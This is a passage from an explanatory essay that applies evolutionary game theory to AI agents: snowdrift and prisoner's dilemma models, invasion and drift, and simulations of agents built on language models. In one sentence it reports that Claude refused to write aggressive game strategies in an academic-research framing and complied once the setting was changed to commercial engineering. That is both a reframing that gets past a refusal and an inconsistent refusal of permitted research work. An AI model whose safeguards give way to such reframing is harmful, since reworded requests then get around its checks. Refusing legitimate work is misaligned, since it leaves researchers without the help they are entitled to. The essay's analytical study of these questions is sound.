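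A singular strategy is a policy at which the gradient is zero. Small changes have no first-order effect there, so two other conditions determine what happens. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) states both conditions.

- **Convergence stability:** dD/dx < 0 at the singular strategy. The gradient is positive just below it and negative just above, so a population that starts nearby moves towards it.
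- **Evolutionary stability:** ∂²A(y, x)/∂y² < 0 at the same point. With the residents fixed at the singular strategy, an invader does worse the further it moves away, at least for small distances.

One condition concerns changing the whole population's policy, and the other concerns changing a single agent's policy while the rest keep theirs. Neither condition implies the other, so all four combinations of meeting or failing them are possible.

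| | Nearby invaders lose | Nearby invaders spread |
|---|---|---|
| **The population moves towards the point** | It arrives and stays | It arrives and then splits in two |
| **The population moves away from the point** | It stays only if it starts exactly there | It never arrives |

A population that arrives at the point and then splits is undergoing evolutionary branching. Biologists pay little attention to the case in which a population stays at the point only if it starts exactly there. EvoLudo, Hauert's set of interactive tutorials, dismisses this case because a population would never reach such a point without careful preparation. A developer can do that preparation by releasing a hundred thousand identical copies at exactly that setting. The copies would resist invasion by slightly different policies, but if an update later shifted all of them slightly, selection would move them further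 away.

### A shared service that splits

The snowdrift game shows how branching can happen. In the game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (2004), Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback studied a version in which effort can take any value instead of being all or nothing.

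For AI agents, the snowdrift could be a software library that two firms share. Each firm's coding agent spends some fraction of its spare budget, between 0 and 1, on fixing faults in the library, and both firms benefit from every fix. An agent that puts in effort x while its partner puts in y earns B(x + y) − C(x), where

B(z) = b₂z² + b₁z and C(x) = c₂x² + c₁x.

A negative b₂ means that benefits have diminishing returns, because agents fix the worst faults first. A negative c₂ means that each further unit of effort adds less to an agent's cost than the one before, perhaps because the agent has to read the whole library before it can fix anything. Each agent's benefit depends on both agents' effort, but its cost depends only on its own.

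An agent that adds a little effort gains B′(2x) and pays C′(x), so the selection gradient is

D(x) = (4b₂ − 2c₂)x + b₁ − c₁,

which is zero at x* = (c₁ − b₁)/(4b₂ − 2c₂). If x* lies between 0 and 1, the population moves towards it when 2b₂ < c₂, and x* resists invaders when b₂ < c₂. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, give a formula for invasion fitness that reduces, when all the residents are at x*, to (b₂ − c₂)(y − x*)².

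Suppose b₂ = −1.5, b₁ = 7, c₂ = −1 and c₁ = 4.6. The gradient is 2.4 − 4x, so effort rises when it is below 0.6 and falls when above. At 0.6, invasion fitness is −0.5(y − 0.6)², which is −0.18 for a free-rider that contributes nothing and −0.08 for an agent that contributes everything it can. The population therefore settles at 0.6 and stays there. Each agent earns 3.84, less than the 4.42 each would earn if all of them contributed 0.94.

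The outcome depends heavily on c₁, which sets how much payoff an agent gives up for its effort. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) reports that effort disappears if c₁ is 8 and rises to the maximum if c₁ is 2. In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, which the paper also considers, effort benefits only the partner. Effort always falls to zero in that game, because an agent that does less gives up less payoff and loses no benefit.

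Now suppose b₂ = −1.4, b₁ = 6, c₂ = −1.6 and c₁ = 4.56. The gradient is 1.44 − 2.4x, and a uniform population again moves to 0.6. But b₂ − c₂ is +0.2, so every other level of effort has positive invasion fitness in a population at 0.6. This fitness is 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072 for a free-rider and 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.032 for a full contributor.

This happens because moderate effort has become the worst choice. Residents get a benefit of 5.184, less a deduction of 2.160 for effort, which leaves them 3.024. An agent that stops contributing loses 2.088 of the benefit but avoids the whole deduction. Raising effort to 1 increases the deduction by 0.800 and the benefit by 0.832. The deduction rises fastest over the first part of the work, and residents stop before most of the part where it rises more slowly. The free-rider is also an exploitative invader, since a resident that meets one is left with only 0.936.

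The population still moves to 0.6 because free-riding is a disadvantage at lower levels of effort. When everyone contributes 0.3, a free-rider's invasion fitness is −0.198, while an agent that contributes slightly more than the others gains. Free-riding becomes an advantage only once common effort passes about 0.55. Every small step up to that level benefits the agent that takes it and raises the average payoff, yet the steps lead to a population that free-riders can invade.

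If a free-rider then appears among residents that all contribute 0.6, free-riders spread to about 7% of the population and stop, because they earn nothing from each other. The drop in total effort makes extra effort more valuable, so the remaining contributors gain by doing more. Their added effort allows free-riders to spread further. By Sasaki and Okada's formulas, the process ends with 58.6% of agents contributing fully and the rest contributing nothing. Average effort falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, but the average payoff falls by 11%, from 3.024 to 2.694. Anyone who monitored only total maintenance would probably miss the change.

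Doebeli and Hauert show the split in a simulated population of 10,000. About one offspring in a hundred differed from its parent in level of effort, typically by 0.005. The population moved together to an effort of 0.6, then separated into high and low contributors. Nobody introduced a free-rider, and partners met at random. Doebeli and Hauert call this result the "Tragedy of the Commune".

Exploiters can therefore arise within a uniform, cooperative population, without an attacker or an outside product. Keeping hostile agents out does not remove this risk if owners can still adjust their own agents. How often this would happen in practice is much less clear, because it depends on the shape of the curves. In the game where the population splits, changing c₂ from −1.6 to −1.3 would make the population settle at 0.48 and stay uniform.

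Some AI training already resembles adaptive dynamics. In self-play, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, and *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) classifies this as a form of adaptive dynamics with only one type in the population, which therefore cannot split. In both versions of the library game, self-play in small steps would bring an agent to 0.6 and stop there because the gradient is zero. Both training runs would look equally finished, but one would have produced a policy that any free-rider can invade. The developer would have to hold the finished policy fixed and try other policies against it to find this out.

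### Prompt edits and model releases

Adaptive dynamics assumes that changes are small, that invaders are rare, and that the population settles after each change before the next begins. How well these assumptions fit AI policies depends on how the policies change.

The assumption that policies change in small steps is reasonable for numerical settings, such as the share of a budget that goes into a common library, and for training that adjusts a model's weights a little at a time. It fits prompts poorly, because a small edit to the text can cause a large change in behavior. Deleting the one sentence that tells an agent to maintain the library could cut the agent's effort from 0.6 to 0.

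Large changes of policy can overturn predictions based on small ones. With b₂ = −0.5, b₁ = 3.4, c₂ = −1.5 and c₁ = 4, the singular strategy is again 0.6, but the population moves away from it. In Doebeli and Hauert's simulations, effort fell to 0 if it started below 0.6 and rose to 1 if it started above. Both end states appear stable against small changes. In a population of free-riders, for example, an agent that contributes 0.1 has an invasion fitness of −0.05. But an agent that jumps to full effort earns 0.4, while the free-riders earn 0 from each other, so it spreads. A free-rider also spreads in a population of full contributors, because it earns 2.9 against their 2.3. If agents can make such jumps, both populations end up as the same mixture, with 40% contributing fully and 60% contributing nothing.

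Jumps in policy also speed up evolution. In the game where the population splits, an agent that moves 0.005 away from the residents at 0.6 has an invasion fitness of 0.000005, so small that its line's survival depends largely on luck. A single edit that turns an agent into a free-rider gives it an invasion fitness 14,400 times as large.

Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, limit the small-change method to gradual evolution within a species. They write that it makes sense to compare very different traits when studying invasive species from other ecosystems. A rival developer's new model seems closer to an invasive species, and even a successor from the same developer may differ a great deal from the model it replaces. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants of a model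 from what it calls Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. A model that inherits many improvements at once can differ a lot from its predecessor.

The definition of invasion fitness still applies when policies differ greatly, because A(y, x) − A(x, x) does not require y to be close to x. A developer can use the gradient to see where gradual tuning is likely to lead, but cannot rely on it for distant policies and has to test those one by one.

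The assumption that a new policy starts out rare fits prompt edits better than model releases, since an edited prompt usually starts with one firm. A new model may reach a large share of users on its first day, and then the newcomers' payoffs from interacting with each other matter from the start.

The assumption that changes come one at a time is probably the least realistic. Hauert requires changes to be infrequent enough for the population to become uniform again between invasions. In the game where the population splits, free-riders who start at 0.1% of a population at 0.6 take about 70 time units in the replicator equation to reach 5%. If a unit is a month, that is almost six years. Developers would release many models in that time, and firms would rewrite their prompts many times. The population would be a mixture for most of that period, so there would be no single resident policy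 x to put into the formula.

In that case one can measure a newcomer against the actual mixture, as Sasaki and Okada do. Suppose that all agents in the library game that settles start as either free-riders or full contributors. They reach a balance in which 63% contribute fully and everyone averages 3.48. An agent that contributes 0.6 would earn 3.60 in this mixture, so it can invade. Someone using a payoff table that covered only the two original policies would miss this and conclude that they coexist permanently, as they do in the game that splits. Sasaki and Okada show that a series of small changes has a similar effect to the invasion, drawing the two groups together or eliminating one of them, until everyone contributes 0.6 and earns 3.84. In the game that splits, the same newcomer would earn 0.048 less than the agents already there, and the free-riders would remain.

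## Can any policy for repeated dealings withstand every invader?

Tit-for-tat looked nearly safe in the ten-round donation game, since defectors did better than it only once they made up more than 94% of the population. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that reciprocal cooperation is likely to evolve wherever individuals meet repeatedly, partly because reciprocal strategies seemed to be evolutionarily stable. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) replied that no pure strategy has this stability. Their argument allows several kinds of invader to be present at once.

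A pure policy for a repeated game contains an instruction for every possible history, and most of those histories never occur when residents deal with each other. Any resident therefore has a possible double that differs from it in one unused instruction. The two behave identically together, so the double is a neutral invader, which alone violates the stability condition. Suppose a second invader brings about the unused situation, then cooperates with partners who respond as the double does and defects against partners who respond as the resident does. In a long enough game, the double earns more from this second invader than the resident does. The double and the resident earn the same against everybody else, so the double earns more overall, however rare the second invader is.

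For tit-for-tat, the double can be tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. The newcomer can be suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. The game has the same ten rounds and payoffs as before, but no policy knows which round is the last. When tit-for-tat plays the suspicious version, they take turns retaliating and earn 10 each. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against the first defection, and earns 17. If 1% of the population is suspicious, tit-for-two-tats averages 0.07 more per game than tit-for-tat.

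Ghatak and colleagues proved that only a pure policy can be stable against several invaders at once, so the two results together rule out every policy. Losing ground to a neutral invader such as tit-for-two-tats does little harm in itself, because nearly everyone still cooperates, but it matters which other policies can invade as a result.

### Indirect invasion

Unconditional cooperators are neutral among tit-for-tat players, since everybody cooperates throughout and earns 20. Suppose they have drifted up to a share y of the population. A rare defector takes 3 from each tit-for-tat player and 30 from each unconditional cooperator, so it averages

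3(1 − y) + 30y = 3 + 27y.

This exceeds 20 once y passes 17/27, or about 63%. Defectors then earn more than either cooperative policy, although they could not have invaded a population made up only of tit-for-tat players. This is an indirect invasion, in which a neutral invader makes it possible for another policy to invade. In Maynard Smith and Price's table, Mice made it possible for Prober-Retaliators to invade in the same way.

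Getting in is not the same as taking over. Let x be the share of tit-for-tat and z the share of defectors. With these three policies, the replicator equation for tit-for-tat simplifies to

dx/dt = xz(18x − 1).

Whenever defectors are present, tit-for-tat grows if it holds more than 1/18 of the population and shrinks if it holds less. A few defectors can spread once unconditional cooperators have drifted past 63% of the population, but they end cooperation for good only if that share has passed 17/18, about 94%. If it has reached 80%, for example, defectors spread to about 30% of the population and then die out because too few unconditional cooperators are left to exploit. Unconditional cooperators end up at about 31%.

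Defection is open to the same kind of attack. García and van Veelen's *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes how a population can move away from it. Suspicious tit-for-tat is neutral among defectors, because there is never any cooperation for it to copy. A third policy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. In the ten-round game, it earns 17 against a suspicious partner and −2 against a defector, so it can invade once suspicious players exceed 2/19 of the population, or about 10.5%.

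These examples are instances of a general theorem. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, consider repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict and the chance of another round is high enough. For every equilibrium of such a game, some neutral invader can drift in and give a second invader an advantage. A working paper with nearly the same title, *In and Out of Equilibrium*, adds that these paths out of equilibrium generally lead towards more cooperation as well as less, but could be rare. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a population will leave an equilibrium soon.

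Simulations suggest that populations don't settle permanently on one policy. In *No Strategy Can Win*, García and van Veelen represented each policy as a machine with any number of internal states, which mutations could add, delete or rewire. Populations of 512 and 1,024 machines, playing games of four rounds on average, moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen conclude that greater sophistication does not remove the instability, since the theorem applies to policies of any complexity. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't free an agent from the problem, though it may help the agent notice sooner that its partners have changed.

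### How much of the population must a resident hold?

The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak weakened the requirement. They let the resident policy tie with invaders and asked how large a share of the population it must hold to avoid being driven out by any group of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they proved that every resident needs at least about half the population to be sure of resisting every invading group. When the future matters enough, the policies that come closest to this minimum include tit-for-tat and all others that are both nice, meaning they never defect first, and retaliatory, meaning they defect immediately after their partner does.

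A barrier of one half is much lower than the 94% barrier against defectors because some invaders help each other. For example, invaders could defect in the first round as a secret handshake. If the partner also defects, they cooperate for the rest of the game, and otherwise they always defect. Two such invaders earn 18 each when they meet, while an invader that meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3 and leaves it with −1. Tit-for-tat then needs more than 19/36 of the population, or 52.8%, to stay ahead. In a game of n rounds, this threshold is (2n − 1)/(4n − 4), which approaches one half as the game gets longer.

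Bendor and Swistak's result supports nice, retaliatory policies, but it covers only a single invasion. A long series of small neutral invasions can still bring the resident policy below half of the population, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The share a policy needs to resist invasion also doesn't predict which policies last. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its previous move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. By the encyclopedia's calculation, unconditional defectors can overturn it once they exceed 10% of the population. Yet policies close to it dominated most of the cooperative populations in simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund.

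### Mistakes break ties

Part of the explanation is that Nowak and Sigmund's agents made mistakes. Without mistakes, changing an instruction that residents never use has no effect on payoffs. Mistakes make every situation arise occasionally, so the double and the resident no longer tie exactly. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure policy can then be an ESS, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

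Tit-for-tat fails that requirement. The table shows average payoffs per round in the donation game with no last round, when every agent makes the wrong move 1% of the time.

| Resident | Residents earn | A rare unconditional cooperator earns | A rare defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.94 | 0.51 | 1.49 |

After a mistake, tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other, while an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating. Unconditional cooperators therefore no longer depend on chance to spread. With only these two policies, selection raises unconditional cooperators to about 99% of the population, and defectors can then invade.

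Win-stay, lose-shift benefits from the same mistakes. When it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 3, which registers as a win, so it keeps defecting until the next mistake. This exploitation keeps unconditional cooperators out of its population and so contributes to its stability.

Whether a policy is evolutionarily stable also depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable when players move simultaneously, errors are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. When players take turns, as two agents exchanging messages usually do, every stable cooperative memory-one policy has to randomise, and none of them is an ESS.

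A small deduction from a policy's payoff can also break ties. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014) subtracted an amount from tit-for-tat players' payoffs for the effort of checking their partners' past moves. For an AI agent, this effort could be the tokens it uses to reread a transcript. However small the deduction, unconditional cooperators replaced tit-for-tat players, and defectors then replaced the cooperators. Adding mutation could turn this collapse into a cycle in which cooperation kept returning.

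### Robustness among memory-one policies

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, accept that neutral invaders will enter the population, and call a resident policy evolutionarily robust if selection never favours an invader. They identified all the robust memory-one residents for any repeated game with two players and two moves. Each one cooperates, defects or alternates when it plays against its own kind.

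Let p₁ to p₄ be a policy's four probabilities of cooperating, in the order that makes tit-for-tat (1, 0, 1, 0). In a donation game with benefit b and cost c, the robust cooperative policies are those with

p₁ = 1, p₃ < (b/c)(1 − p₂) and p₄ < (b/c − 1)(1 − p₂).

With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift qualify, but unconditional cooperation does not. A generous tit-for-tat that forgives a share q of defections qualifies as long as q is below 2/3. The gradient for forgiveness reached zero at almost exactly this value in the earlier example with 1% mistakes.

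This guarantee holds against invaders with any length of memory, because an opponent gains nothing from remembering more than a memory-one player does. But all policies with p₁ = 1, including unconditional cooperation, are neutral towards each other when nobody makes mistakes. A population can therefore drift out of the robust set without losing to an invader.

The conditions also determine how serious a threat zero-determinant strategies pose. These memory-one policies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. An agent using an extortionate one is guaranteed a multiple of what its partner earns. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent can force a ratio of two to one by cooperating with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperated and never after its partner defected.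 Against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 2.29 per round and its partner earns 1.14.

But when two extortioners meet, each tries to earn twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn nothing. Extortion therefore spreads to just 20% of a population of unconditional cooperators. It can't enter a tit-for-tat population, because tit-for-tat keeps the two payoffs equal and both again fall to zero. Among defectors, extortion is neutral, and once extortioners exceed 7/15 of the population, unconditional cooperators can invade. This fits the summary in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that extortion can catalyze cooperation but is never a stable outcome of evolution. Partners that learn are more vulnerable to extortion, because their best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate and accept the smaller share.

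All these guarantees assume fixed payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin also let payoffs evolve, in simulated populations of 100 that started with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Mutations could raise both, adding 1.25 units of benefit for each extra unit of cost. At first nearly everybody cooperated, so selection favoured higher stakes, which made mutual cooperation more rewarding. At a cost of 5, for example, the benefit is 8 and two cooperators earn 3 each instead of 2. But the ratio of benefit to cost falls from 3 to 1.6. Win-stay, lose-shift stops being robust when the ratio reaches 2, and the highest rate at which tit-for-tat can forgive defections and remain robust falls from 67% to 37.5%.

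Defectors took over while the reward for mutual cooperation was still rising, and average payoffs often fell. This depended on costs rising along with benefits, since cooperation remained stable when mutations raised only the benefit. Something similar could happen with AI agents if firms let them take on larger joint projects because the small ones went well. The stability test would then be out of date even if no agent's policy had changed, because it was based on the payoffs from smaller projects.

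### Finite populations and the 1/N benchmark

Drift needs a measure of its own, because in a finite population luck can carry any invader to victory. The fixation probability is the chance that one invader's descendants eventually make up the whole population. For owners who copy each other with the probability given earlier, it is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ Πⱼ e^(−βΔⱼ)),

where N is the size of the population, i runs from 1 to N − 1, j runs from 1 to i, β is the intensity of selection, and Δⱼ is the invaders' payoff lead when there are j of them. For a neutral invader every Δⱼ is zero, so each of the N terms in the denominator equals 1 and ρ = 1/N. The intuition is that without selection, each of the N agents is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over. Selection favours an invader whose fixation probability is above 1/N and opposes one whose probability is below it.

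In a population of 100 tit-for-tat players in the ten-round game, with payoffs averaged per round and β = 1, a lone unconditional cooperator has a one in 100 chance of taking over, while a lone defector has less than a one in 10³⁴ chance. Testing only for invaders with a payoff advantage would miss this difference, because neither has one.

The usual models assume that mutations (switches to a random new policy) are so rare that one invader wins or dies out before the next arrives. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that this assumption leads models to understate cooperation. They simulated 100 agents that could choose among unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation and a tit-for-tat that forgave 10% of defections. An agent that cooperated lost 70% as much as its partner gained. When fewer than about 0.4% of updates were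 mutations, nearly all agents defected nearly all the time. At rates between roughly 2.5% and 6%, about 90% of moves were cooperative.

Frequent mutation helps by maintaining a few defectors, which break the tie between the cooperative policies. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat leads unconditional cooperation by 9z when defectors hold a share z, because it loses only 1 to each defector instead of 10. With 2% defectors the lead is 0.18 per game, small but enough to oppose the drift. Mutation also keeps adding reciprocators to populations of defectors, until there are enough reciprocators at once to do well. A deployment that removes every misbehaving agent therefore also removes the pressure that favors reciprocators over unconditional cooperators. Exposing agents to simulated defectors might have a similar effect to leaving real ones in, if owners chose which agents to copy partly by those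 results.

### Large, varied populations

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, August 2026) takes this much further, studying populations of up to 100,000 agents that remember one or two rounds. A policy consists of four probabilities with one round of memory and sixteen with two. At each update, an agent either adopts a random new policy or compares its payoff with that of another randomly chosen agent and perhaps copies that agent's policy.

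Nowak set each probability in the random policies to 0.0001 a third of the time, to 0.9999 a third of the time, and to a random value in between the rest of the time. This sampling favours nearly deterministic policies, such as tit-for-tat, while still allowing mistakes.

The simulations covered a grid of 289 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games, stag hunts (in which each player does best by matching the other) and harmony games (in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does). With 1,000 agents, a mutation rate of 1% and two rounds of memory, populations reached the highest possible average payoff in every game. Where taking turns gave a higher average payoff than constant cooperation, the agents came to take turns. In the donation game, populations of 1,000 or 10,000 maintained high cooperation even when the cost of cooperating was 99.7% of the benefit.

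Agents earned much more in larger populations. When the cost was about 95% of the benefit, agents with two rounds of memory reached a median of 54% of the maximum payoff in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000. Nowak found that cooperation typically collapses through indirect invasion, because drift makes the reciprocators too lenient. In a large population, mutation can maintain a mix of policies that slows this drift.

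In many snowdrift games, agents with only one round of memory got stuck with lower payoffs than they could have earned. Two players do best in these games by taking turns at cooperating. They can swap roles every round, or hold the same roles for a long time, until a mistake reshuffles them. Holding roles fairly gives an equally high payoff, but policies that take the better role after each mistake usually displace it. Average payoff then falls, and policies that swap every round can no longer invade, even though a population of them would earn more. Nowak calls this the "Hold-trap".

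These findings are consistent with García and van Veelen's theorem because they concern the whole community, whose average payoff can stay high while individual policies come and go. The result also depends on conditions that a developer could easily fail to meet. With 1,000 agents and strong selection, cooperation prevailed nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%, but below 0.01% the population spent more time defecting than cooperating. When Nowak drew new policies evenly from all possibilities, few games reached the maximum. It is also unclear how the result carries over to language-model agents, which can condition on far more than two rounds and whose variants do not come from a known distribution. I think it is good evidence that variety can protect cooperation, but weak evidence about any particular AI market.

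### What a claim of resistance has to specify

A developer can't truthfully claim that a policy for repeated dealings withstands every invader, though a claim that specifies the invaders, error rate, payoffs and period can be true. For example, with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a 1% error rate, neither rare unconditional cooperators nor rare unconditional defectors can invade win-stay, lose-shift. If the benefit is 1.5 instead, this is no longer true, because defectors earn more than the residents.

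The period matters because drift takes time. Among 100 tit-for-tat players that make no mistakes, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator have about a 1 in 63 chance of passing the 63% mark. Suppose one such agent appears each month, and its line either dies out or passes the mark before the next one appears. Defectors then have about a 17% chance of getting an opening within a year and an 85% chance within ten years. An operator could plan around a claim of resistance "for one year, with a 17% risk", even though it sounds less impressive than "evolutionarily stable". For example, the operator could check every few months whether its agents still retaliate.

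It is hard to decide which invaders to test a policy against. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show that a model with only tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection overestimates cooperation compared with one that includes every policy responding to the partner's last move. They recommend including all policies of the same complexity instead of a hand-picked few. This is feasible for policies that remember one round (16 deterministic policies, ignoring the opening move) or two (65,536), but not for agents that act on long conversations. García and Traulsen also think it unlikely that the details of commercial agents will become fully transparent, so a developer would have to choose the class of invaders without knowing what its competitors are about to release.

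## What happened when exploitative language-model agents met cooperative ones?

Since 2024, several research groups have put language-model agents into evolutionary simulations. Exploitative agents mostly lost in long two-player games and mostly won in large groups. Few of the researchers introduced a single invader into a uniform population, which is the situation the ESS conditions describe. Most started from a mixture of policies and recorded which one took over. The payoffs they published are still enough to work out how a lone exploiter would have done.

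### Pairs that meet a thousand times

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because language models that choose one move at a time often miss simple patterns, such as a partner copying their moves. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English, which ChatGPT-4o turned into Python code. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Players scored 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0.

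Twelve agents then competed in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations. Each agent had one of the three attitudes, and before every match it drew a strategy at random from the 25 that expressed that attitude. After every agent had played every other, one was picked with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a copy of it replaced a random member of the population. The process repeated until all 12 had the same attitude.

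With the plainest prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 per round from each other. An aggressive agent earned only 2.09 from them, so its invasion fitness is −0.91. It outscored its partner, which earned 1.55, but that is not enough to invade. The cooperative strategies protected themselves much as tit-for-tat does, by cooperating in nearly every round with each other but in only 37% of rounds with aggressive partners.

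An aggressive population is also stable, because its members earn 1.81 from each other and a cooperative newcomer earns 1.55, which is 0.26 less. The invasion barrier is therefore 0.91/(0.91 + 0.26), or 78%, and aggressive agents take over a large population only if they already make up more than 78% of it.

When each attitude started with four of the 12 places, 14% of runs ended with only aggressive agents. When aggressive agents started with eight places, 66% did, even though eight of 12 is only 67%, well short of the 78% barrier. This happened because no agent plays against itself. An aggressive agent then meets seven aggressive agents and four others, while a cooperative agent meets eight aggressive agents and three others. Both average 1.94 per round, so luck decides the first replacements, and aggressive agents took over about as often as their starting share would suggest.

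Willis and colleagues did not start any runs with a lone invader, but its chances can be calculated from their payoffs and copying rule. A single aggressive agent among 11 cooperative ones has about a 2.8% chance of taking over, a third of the 8.3% chance a neutral invader would have. A single cooperative agent among 11 aggressive ones has about an 8.6% chance. So aggression is an ESS against cooperators in a large population, but in a population of 12, a lone cooperator is no less likely to take over than a neutral invader.

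Willis and colleagues also tried two other prompts. In one, the model had to criticise and rewrite its own strategy. The other described a situation such as a trade negotiation, without using game theory terms. With either prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned less than its cooperative ones against every kind of opponent, so cooperators could invade an aggressive population however small their initial share. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers, but stopped refusing when they changed the setting to commercial engineering.

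In another set of runs, each move had a 10% chance of flipping, and more runs ended in aggression. For Claude with the self-critique prompt, the share rose from 16% to 37% when the three attitudes started in equal numbers. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression, because a partner cannot tell a mistake from an attack. Near-equal payoffs may be enough to explain Claude's result. With errors, all of its payoffs fell between 1.95 and 2.24, so the three attitudes did about equally well, and an attitude that starts with a third of the population and has no disadvantage should win about a third of the time.

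The design is limited as an invasion test because an aggressive agent draws a new strategy for every match, so the results reflect the average of 25 strategies. Copying passes on the attitude but not the strategy, so even a very effective exploiter among the 25 could not spread on its own. A developer who wants to know whether any invader can succeed needs to know how the best of the 25 would do, which the average doesn't show.

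### Newer models, and what the 77% means

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running each simulation 500 times instead of 100. When the attitudes started equal and nobody made errors, cooperation was the most common outcome for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral attitude was the most common in the other two, in one case by only four runs out of 500. Aggression prevailed in at most 27% of runs, less than the one-third expected by chance.

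The payoffs behind these results work as an invasion table. These are some of the combinations from the two studies, without errors:

| Model and prompt | Cooperative residents earn | A rare aggressive agent earns | Aggressive residents earn | A rare cooperative agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, plain | 3.00 | 2.09 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 2.99 | 1.42 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
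| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 2.98 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, plain | 3.00 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario | 2.57 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 0.99 |

In all 18 combinations in the two studies, a rare aggressive agent earns less than the cooperative residents, by 0.18 to 1.92. In 13 of the 18, a rare cooperative agent earns more than the aggressive residents, so an aggressive population could not last. These results are the best evidence so far that cooperative policies written by language models can resist exploiters in long two-player games.

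The study's most alarming result is for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the scenario prompt, where 77% of runs ended in aggression. Those runs began with aggressive agents in eight of the 12 places, and 10% of moves were errors. With that head start, an attitude with no other advantage would have won 67% of runs, so aggression gained about ten percentage points. That is too much to be luck over 500 runs, but it is far from showing that Gemini agents turn aggressive three times out of four. Without errors, aggression won 65% of runs.

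Two other combinations also finished above 67% under these conditions: Gemini 2.5 Flash with self-critique (73%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the scenario prompt (70%, which could be luck). These three are the only combinations among the newer models in which aggressive residents earn more from each other than a rare cooperative agent earns from them. This match suggests that a simple payoff table can predict which populations will get stuck in aggression, but it doesn't prove it, because the payoffs come from games without errors.

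Zúñiga Bolívar, like Willis and colleagues, warns that self-critique makes aggressive strategies more competitive. Averaged over all opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones with the plain prompt and 91% as much with self-critique. But their relative earnings rose largely because they became less aggressive. The gap in cooperation rates between aggressive and cooperative agents shrank from 56 percentage points to 16, and aggressive agents earned 2.43 from each other instead of 1.00. The resulting policy is more likely to spread but does less harm if it spreads.

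The 500 runs make the results look more precise than they are, because all the runs for a combination reuse the same 75 strategies. Repeating the runs averages out chance in the simulation but not in which strategies the model happened to write. A correction to the paper shows that the set of strategies can affect the results. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets had originally contained only 21 and 7 strategies, and once Zúñiga Bolívar generated them in full, the count of cooperative outcomes rose from nine to ten. Comparisons between providers are also unreliable because each provider's own model turned its strategies into code, so a poor translation would look like a difference in the model's character.

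### Short games and changing partners

Agents have plenty of time to retaliate over a thousand rounds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used much shorter games, which had a fixed chance of ending after each round. The tournaments had 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, two agents running on an OpenAI model, and two on Google's Gemini. The language models chose each move during play.

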